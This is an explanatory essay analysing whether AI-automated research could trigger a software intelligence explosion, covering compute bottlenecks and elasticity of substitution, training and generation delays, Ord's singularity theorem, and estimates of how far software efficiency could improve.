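Since then, the line has been fairly straight. With data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. If each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, then 14 points a year means effective compute grew about 8.6-fold a year. This is close to the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues calculated by multiplying the gains from hardware, spending and algorithms.

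The top score jumped in November, when Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in the November 11 issue of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The September trend line had predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new score was just below the top of the expected range.

But part of the jump probably comes from Epoch AI recalculating the whole index as new results come in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but the November newsletter listed it at 169. Lee's score for GPT-5.6 Sol was also about a point higher than the one in the September data. If every leading model moved up by similar amounts, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 170 on the September scale, two points above the trend and well within the range.

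Progress may still have sped up slightly. In Epoch AI's September data, the best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then reached 162.5 by June 2026, or about 18 points a year. If Fable 5.2's adjusted score is right, that faster pace continued until November. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, the same figure METR got when it included models from all developers in its assessment of Anthropic. But each score is uncertain by two to four points, and choosing slightly different models as end points would change the result.

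The index also covers only what tests can measure. Even its two top-scoring models fell short in Hong's trial of everyday work, so a faster rise in the score doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving as a researcher at the same rate.

A nearly straight line is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems, because the early stages would be hard to see. In Chan and colleagues' example, software progress is 72% faster after eight months, but the software has improved only slightly more than it would have at the old pace. The best model would score about one point above the trend, which is less than the error in a typical score. The gap would grow to about five points after a year and 23 points after 17 months, when progress would be ten times as fast.

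## Whether experiments would run short of computing power

The calculation in which AI progress becomes ten times faster within a few years includes only researchers, not the compute they need for most experiments. If a company went from a few thousand human researchers to a few million artificial ones without adding chips, each would have about a thousandth as much compute for experiments as a human researcher has now.

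Experiments already take up most of the compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs for released models. The other 90% went to experiments and to training unreleased models.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes the sceptics' objection, which he doesn't find convincing. They argue that a company can get more out of its chips by choosing experiments better and stopping the bad ones early, but only up to a point. After that, adding researchers achieves nothing, and progress slows because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the last.

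### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula that combines two inputs:

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or artificial) and *Y* is research output. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters compared with labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they replace each other perfectly. The lower ρ is, the more output depends on whichever input is scarcer.

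Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute caps what extra researchers can add. Take ρ = −0.4, which makes σ about 0.71, and give compute and labour equal weight, so that *a* = 0.5. Because ρ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks as the workforce grows. With unlimited researchers it disappears, which leaves

$$Y = 0.5^{1/(-0.4)} = 2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$$

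So if the compute stays fixed, no number of researchers could raise output to even six times today's level. The result changes a lot with σ:

| Researchers compared with today | Output if σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
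| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Going from thousands of researchers to millions corresponds roughly to the thousandfold row. Greenblatt's formula for Mythos Preview multiplies a power of labour by a power of compute. This is the σ = 1 case, so there is no ceiling on the gains from adding labour.

The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute. With ρ at −0.4, the weight is about 0.69 if doubling research output takes a fortyfold gain in productivity, which is in line with Anthropic's estimate for overall progress. That weight lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to about 2.6, while a weight of 0.3 would raise it to 20.

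Even if research output could rise only 5.7-fold, progress would be noticeably faster for a while. Suppose unlimited artificial researchers arrived overnight, software now doubles every 4.5 months, λ is 1 and β is 0.72, which makes r 1.39. The first doubling would take about three and a half weeks. But because research output couldn't rise any further, each doubling would take 65% longer than the one before, and the pace would fall back to today's in just under six months. By then the company would have made about 16 months of progress at the old rate. After that, without more chips, progress would be slower than it is today.

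Having no ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case requires:

- **If σ is above 1,** progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler model without compute.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** r has to be above 1/(1−*a*), which is 2 when compute and labour have equal weight.
- **If σ is below 1,** progress can accelerate without end only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of people could set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

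Even the middle case, where σ is 1, is demanding, since Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Davidson thinks returns are "comfortably good enough" for an explosion in that case, but it looks like a closer call on those estimates.

### What AI companies' spending shows

The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI used this figure as an example to argue that a software intelligence explosion could stall before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

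Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They gathered yearly data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That gave them 27 observations. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive compared with staff. If σ is 2, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use four times as much compute per employee, and compute will take a larger share of its budget. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and compute's share will fall.

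This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that is right, researchers can easily replace compute and the objection fails.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Perhaps useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, because a method that works on a small model may not work on a big one. In that case, the important input is not compute but the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for:

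$$E = x \cdot \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{compute for the largest training runs}}$$

Here *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is as informative as a full-size one, *x* is 1,000. With *E* in place of *K*, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

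The two versions give different results because compute got much cheaper relative to wages, while the rapid growth of training runs made near-frontier experiments more expensive. In both versions, companies shifted spending from staff to compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they seem to have been replacing people with chips, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they seem to have needed them whatever the cost.

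Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so in the second version only staff numbers can respond to prices. They admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong". You's estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments suggests a very different split, though the two sources may define "training" differently. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not distort the results, but an error that changed over time would.

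The rest of the data has problems too. The headcounts include people who don't do research. Many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. They also treat all researchers as equally good. When they checked other subsets of the data, they got the same two opposite answers.

They don't say which version is right. The first has better data. However, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation reversed the result, when it should have left it unchanged if the first version were correct.

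The question was still open in autumn 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest how companies could get better evidence. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with people and cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, σ is low.

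A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, simulates software progress thousands of times with different plausible values for the unknowns, and 49% of the runs end in an explosion. But the model includes only the compute that runs artificial researchers, and Tadepalli says it doesn't cover shortages of compute for experiments or training. Adding another fixed input would presumably lower the 49%, but nobody can say by how much without a good estimate of σ.

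### Davidson's reply

Davidson's main argument is that the factory figures give implausibly low ceilings on the speed of software progress. Economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these put the maximum speed at between 2 and 100 times today's. If a company suddenly had trillions of the most capable researchers imaginable, they could run smaller experiments, tune every piece of code, think of much better ideas and stop failing experiments early. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible", so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

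These are intuitions, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low maximum. The lowest maximums now look doubtful. METR's assessment implies that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, while people still led most of the work. If the maximum were 2, AI could speed up progress only slightly more. But Anthropic was also getting more chips during that period, so this isn't a clean test of what happens when compute is fixed.

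Davidson also objects to extrapolating so far from the factory data. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an AI company might have a thousand times as many researchers per chip. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show labour replacing capital more easily, perhaps because firms have time to find new ways of working. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the company has to run long experiments to find out which new ways work better.

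Factory data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Eight AI researchers surveyed by forecasters gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Jaffe and Sherburn's tests with one chip also suggest that researchers' ability matters. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the chip time, so good judgement had replaced more than half of the compute.

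### Cheaper experiments and bigger models

Another of Davidson's replies could make σ irrelevant. Researchers need compute for experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the output, whatever σ is. The condition for acceleration would then again be that r is above 1.

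Sceptics can answer with the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second version. Suppose a company tests its ideas on models 1% as large as its best one, measured by effective compute. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets it run twice as many tests at the old size. But the company will also use that algorithm to train a best model twice as large in effective compute, and a test at 1% of that size needs twice as much effective compute as before. The company can therefore run only as many useful experiments as it could with the old algorithm.

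To escape this, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, so that researchers could learn from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the full size. If *x* goes from 10 to 1,000 and stays there, the company gets a one-time hundredfold increase in useful experiments, and then the bottleneck returns.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether small experiments can predict results in larger models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the methods. But small experiments may reveal little about what works as the largest models keep growing. For example, the Transformer's advantage barely shows in small training runs, and the result of Anthropic's weak-to-strong study did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

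Davidson thinks the past decade supports his view. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to. If progress in algorithms depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it hasn't.

This is a good argument against a σ of zero. It is weaker against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same decade and may have partly made up for the missing experiments. And if many algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, ever larger training runs may have kept progress looking steady.

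A company could also avoid this shortage by pausing the growth of its best model. It could use every efficiency gain to run a rapidly growing number of AI researchers, each no cleverer than before, and to test more ideas on models of the same size. It could then apply everything they had found in one much larger training run, at the risk that methods untested at that scale would fail.

There may also be ways to improve AI that need few large experiments, such as better tools around a model or better training data. Davidson argues that a company needs only one of these to work, so the objection succeeds only if a shortage of compute would hold back all of them.

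He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, that increase would take five years, so a milder acceleration could fall well short of his definition and still change a great deal.

Davidson also expects compute to matter little in the early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But with only a thousand times as many researchers, the results already differ about threefold, which would matter to a company. The table above gives 10 times today's output for a ρ of −0.2 (σ = 0.83) and 32 times for a ρ of 0.

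### If the supply of chips can grow

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of compute, but companies keep buying chips. Under the production function, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's experimental compute grew at that rate for two years, a ceiling of 5.7 would rise to about 62. The added compute would help much less if experiments have to grow with the largest models, which would probably grow too.

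AI could also speed up the supply of chips by helping to design better ones and by earning the money to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model when the combined effect of these feedback loops outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

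A made-up example with two fields shows how the condition works. Suppose that improving software by 1% makes software advance 0.7% faster in absolute terms. To keep up the same *percentage* growth, it would have to advance 1% faster, so software alone fades. Suppose the same is true of hardware. Now add links between the two, so that a 1% improvement in either also makes the other advance 0.4% faster. When both improve by 1%, each advances

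$$0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1\%$$

faster, which is more than enough, and growth accelerates. With links of only 0.2 the sum would be 0.9, and both would fade. For any number of fields, Davidson and colleagues put all these responses in a table, or matrix, and growth is explosive if its dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

AI doesn't have to do all the work to cause explosive growth. According to the calculations in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough. The effect builds up steeply, since automating 8% would only double the economy's long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because hardware research has historically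 suffered much less from diminishing returns than other fields.

The 13% figure is surprisingly low, and it depends on an assumption that favors the believers. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks done by AI and tasks done by people at exactly 1, so a shortage of human work can never cap output. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are real and important. If so, additional AI workers would add less and less, and growth would fade unless AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough. They show that fast enough automation could keep growth explosive, but they don't show that automation will be that fast.

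Even after the threshold is crossed, decades could pass before growth became extreme if the loops are only slightly stronger than they need to be. But one simulation, which leaves out the bottlenecks, reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. A singularity here is the point at which the equations give infinite output, which in practice means the model is no longer usable.

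Six years is far longer than the months in some forecasts of a software explosion. Even if AI designed a new chip in a week, building a plant to make it and a data centre to house it could take years. Local opposition can add to the wait. Cunningham and colleagues report that residents' objections led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

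## Training time and other delays between generations

Software can improve without new factories, but a better method speeds up research only after a company has designed a new model, trained it, tested it and put it to work. The time this cycle takes is called the generation time. The longest part is usually the training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress.

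Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it expects this growth to stop around 2027, at about nine months. The reason comes from Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. A company that starts a very long run will lose to one that starts later with better algorithms and chips. In a simple model, the longest run worth doing is one year divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which gives

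$$\frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} \approx 0.71 \text{ years}$$

or about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about one month. Faster progress would therefore push companies towards shorter runs, if a short run can still produce a good enough model.

### Ord's theorem

The usual growth equations leave out generation time because they assume that every improvement helps with research immediately, so they end in a singularity when r is above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how much this result depends on treating progress as continuous.

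Ord's alternative moves in steps. If $A_n$ is an AI system's ability after *n* turns of the loop, and $f(A_n)$ is the improvement that the next turn brings, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Suppose every turn takes a month. Ability then never becomes infinite, however large the steps are, because a year contains only twelve turns and each adds a finite amount. If the first turn doubled ability, the second multiplied it by 4, the third by 8 and so on, ability would rise over the year by a factor of $2^{78}$, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$. In the twelfth month it would be doubling every two and a half days.

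A singularity needs the turns themselves to get shorter. Call the length of the *n*th turn $T_n$ and the improvement it brings $\Delta A_n$. Ord's theorem is that there is a singularity if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For ability to grow past every limit in a finite time, infinitely many turns of the loop have to fit into that time, and their improvements have to add up to more than any limit. If the first condition fails, the loop has turned only finitely many times by any given date, so ability is still finite, however large the improvements are. If the second fails, ability has a ceiling.

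The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers do the work of making computers faster, and run on those computers themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

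Speed doubles infinitely many times within four years, so there is a singularity at the end of the fourth.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but it now takes a month, and so does every doubling after it. The total time therefore grows without limit, and the singularity disappears. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. But their speed is doubling every month, so by the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

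Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the program that organises its own work. But these loops change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same. Designing a better way to pre-train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fell, continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate once they stopped falling, and level off as AI approached other limits.

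### Fast growth without a singularity

The theorem supports sceptics less than it seems to, since hardly anyone expects AI to become infinitely capable. Suppose the first generation takes a month, the second takes half a month, the third takes a third of a month, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, but AI would still go through more than 90,000 generations in the first year.

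Ord gives a less exotic example. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

The length of the delay therefore matters more than whether the curve ever reaches infinity. We can get a rough idea of its effect by going back to Chan and colleagues' example, in which progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months. Keep the same starting pace and the same values of λ and β, but let research effort rise only when a new model goes to work:

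| Time between models | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|
| None (continuous progress) | 17 months |
| 1 month | 21 months |
| 3 months | 27 months |
| 6 months | 36 months |

A six-month wait roughly doubles the time, which would matter a great deal to a government trying to respond, but progress still accelerates. With three months between models, software would be nearly 300,000 times better after three years, unless it reached some other limit first.

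Generation time also affects how we should read the evidence. Ord shows that a measure of AI could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever without a singularity, though many people would see those first months as the start of one. Estimates of r above 1 have a similar weakness, because they cover a limited past period, while the theorem's conditions concern the whole future of the loop. Ord still counts such estimates as evidence, but wants researchers to also study how far generation times could fall. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

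### Improving a model without retraining it

A company doesn't have to train a new model from scratch for every improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that companies can apply after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. For each technique, the paper estimates how much more training compute a model without it would need to do equally well. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

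These gains are often narrow. One of the techniques trains a model on examples of people following instructions and on people's preferences between answers. It improved results on instruction-following tests as much as a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests.

Other techniques make a model much more expensive to use. Having a model generate 100 solutions to a mathematical problem and a second model choose the best improved performance as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would, but it made each answer cost about 200 times as much. A company that used this technique for all its artificial researchers' work could run only about 1/200 as many of them on the same chips. Davidson, Denain and colleagues also couldn't tell how much the techniques would achieve together.

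Redoing the later stages of training can also help a lot. The developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average test score from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pre-training, according to Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*.

Later training may also stop being a quick way to improve models as companies do more of it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that the compute for training models to reason had grown much faster than the compute for pre-training. At that rate, tripling it would soon take about as much compute as tripling the whole training budget. A company that used this much compute for every update would need long training runs again, unless it had a lot more chips.

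### Making training faster

The other way to shorten the loop is to speed up training itself, and AI already helps with this. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests many versions of a program, made an important piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster on average, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The whole training run gets shorter by less than that, because this code is only part of the work. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system at Meta that writes low-level chip code in hours, where engineers needed weeks. Its code ran 1.25 to 17 times faster on the company's tasks.

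People have made much larger cuts to the training time of smaller models. *FastFold* (2022) reduced the training time of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from 11 days to 67 hours. *ScaleFold* (2024) got initial training down to 10 hours. But part of the gain came from using more chips, which a company can't do if its largest run already uses all its chips.

More efficient training can produce a better model in the same time or an equally good one sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought suggest splitting the gain between the two. If training became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days, a third of its length, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

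Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. His best guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in the most extreme forecasts. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings.

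This estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times faster than today. The table gives the time until the model reaches infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
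|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take 2 to 3.5 times as long. Davidson concludes that it is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or companies find large improvements that don't need retraining.

These results are good evidence that retraining would delay acceleration, but weaker evidence about how far acceleration could go. The model reaches infinity only because nothing in it sets a minimum generation time. In the model, half of the compute trains the AI continuously, so a better training method helps at once, whereas a real company has to finish a run and switch to the new AI. Davidson also assumes that a company can keep dividing training among its chips as runs get shorter, and accepts that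 retraining could slow progress much more if it can't. Each adjustment to a network's weights builds on the previous one, so there is probably a limit to how short a run can get.

### Testing and release

When Davidson wrote his note in early 2025, training a leading model took about three months, but the gap between releases was closer to one or two years. Part of that gap comes after a model works but before it is released. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum essay, points out that OpenAI released its o1 model on December 5, 2024, 12 weeks after previewing it on September 12. For o3, the wait was almost 17 weeks.

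The time between releases can also be shorter than the generation time, because a company can start training one model before it releases the previous one. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and Grok 4.6 about a month later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company spent more time on Grok 4.6's main training run, then added fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of that work may have started before Grok 4.5 came out, so the generation time could well have been longer than a month.

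A company can use a model for its own research before releasing it, so a delay in public release doesn't have to slow the loop. Testing the model before internal use would slow it. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring independent evaluations at that stage, and perhaps limiting how much AI's capabilities may rise in a given period.

Suppose such an evaluation took a month, and the company couldn't start training the next model until it was over. With three-month training runs, each generation would take a third longer. If training ever took only a day, the evaluation would take up nearly all of the time between generations, and the company could produce no more than about twelve generations a year.

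## Whether the result would be wild superintelligence

If AI research sped up greatly despite scarce chips and long training runs, a company would have much better software, but not necessarily a wild superintelligence. For that, AI would have to become smarter and not just cheaper to run, software would need a lot of room to improve, and skill at AI research would have to carry over to nearly everything else.

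### More workers or smarter ones

In most models of the feedback loop, better software lets a company run more copies of the same artificial researcher but doesn't make the copies any smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI that can work on efficiency can also work on intelligence, and would presumably do whichever helped more. But these models don't include how intelligence itself would grow.

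Filling that gap is hard because researchers don't agree on what to measure. Most tests count the tasks an AI system can do, but Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. A model that needed enormous amounts of training for each skill could rank low on his scale even if it could do almost any job.

Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would still have to decide by how much. In chess, every 400-point lead in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have gained points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress is linear in rating points but exponential in the odds of winning. In the same way, AI's intelligence could be accelerating on one reasonable scale and not on another.

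Some scales can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If the share of steps an AI system gets right rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, the average number of steps between mistakes rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, and it becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's collection with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

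Another problem is how to compare cleverer researchers with more researchers. Chan and colleagues' growth model treats the two as interchangeable. A simple example shows how badly that can go. Suppose attempts at a problem vary in quality along a bell curve, and only the best attempt counts. The table measures quality in standard deviations (SDs), where about two-thirds of attempts fall within one SD of the average:

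| Number of attempts | Expected quality of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | average |
| 1,000 | 3.2 SDs above average |
| 1 million | 4.9 SDs above average |
| 1 billion | 6.1 SDs above average |

Going from a thousand attempts to a million improves the best one by less than 2 standard deviations (SDs). A researcher whose average attempt was 5 SDs better would typically match the best of the million on the first try, with no need to search through the rest. A large number of researchers is a better substitute for ability when a computer can pick out the best attempt, or when many small contributions add up. Both are often true in AI research, so a labour explosion could still achieve a lot.

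Millions of AI researchers might meet some definitions of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' standard is to outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of work, which 20 million expert-level copies could do in under six days if the work divided perfectly. In practice it wouldn't, so the copies would also have to think faster. Numbers alone may not meet Chalmers's standard, a gap like the one between a person and a mouse, since a million mice are no better at algebra than one.

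### How far software could improve

On a fixed stock of chips, software can't improve forever. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how far it could go in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They look at training efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and start by comparing AI with the human brain:

1. A person's brain does the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ calculations over a lifetime of learning.
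2. They assume that the first AI able to take over AI research will need about $10^{28}$ calculations to reach a similar level.
3. A person therefore learns about 10,000 times more efficiently, which is four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Because the inputs are so uncertain, they widen this to between two and six.

People are not perfect learners either, so Davidson and Houlden also list ways in which a learner could do better than the brain:

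| Possible improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more experience than fits into a human life | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning material | 3 to 300 times |
| No need to obey the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning method than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
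| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the rows may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The row with the largest factor comes from a rule of thumb that language models do best with about 20 tokens of training text per weight. The brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ connections between its cells but takes in only about $10^9$ moments of experience in 30 years, counting one per second, so by that rule it is severely undertrained. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, but the estimate doesn't depend on it much, since the other six rows still multiply to between 700 and 900 million.

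A more serious worry is that Davidson and Houlden's estimates are all guesses, and that multiplying them assumes a company could have every gain at once. The total is also far larger than any gain on record. Algorithmic progress cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years, and even the bottom of their range is more than a thousand times larger than that factor.

The answer also depends on the starting point, because a less efficient first automated researcher has more room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten times as much training for the starting model, which is part of why its central estimate is about 12 orders of magnitude. If human and partly automated researchers find most of the big efficiency gains first, less will be left for an intelligence explosion.

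A distant limit can still slow progress early on. Davidson and Houlden's central value for r, the returns to research effort, is 1.2. They assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software, reaching zero at the limit. It therefore drops below 1 after software has covered

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

of the distance, counted in doublings. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, acceleration ends after less than two of them, when training is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. Software would keep improving after that, but more and more slowly. So a sceptic could be right that the acceleration would be short, and still be wrong about how far AI would get.

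Better hardware could continue to drive AI progress after software improvements run out. Forethought's note on physical limits estimates that chips could become about 200 times more energy efficient with present technology, and a few million times more efficient close to the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. But these gains would come more slowly than software gains because they would need new factories.

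### What "years of progress" means for ability

Davidson and Houlden convert orders of magnitude into years using the recent growth of effective compute, about tenfold a year. That growth comes from more and better chips as well as better software. At that pace, software with 6 to 16 orders of magnitude left to gain has room for 6 to 16 years of progress. At software's own recent pace of about threefold a year, the same gains would take 13 to 34 years.

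It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT and another three to get to OpenAI's o3. Over those six years, AI went from having trouble keeping a story straight to solving difficult mathematical problems. If AI started level with the best researchers and improved by that much again, it would be surprising for it to end up only slightly better than them.

But "that much again" needs a scale. Ryan Greenblatt suggests one in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He guesses that each tenfold gain from software could give a company three times as many copies, 1.25 times the thinking speed and 1.2 SDs of skill, measured against the people in a profession. Six such gains would bring

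$$3^6 \approx 730 \text{ times the copies}, \quad 1.25^6 \approx 3.8 \text{ times the speed}, \quad 6 \times 1.2 = 7.2 \text{ SDs}$$

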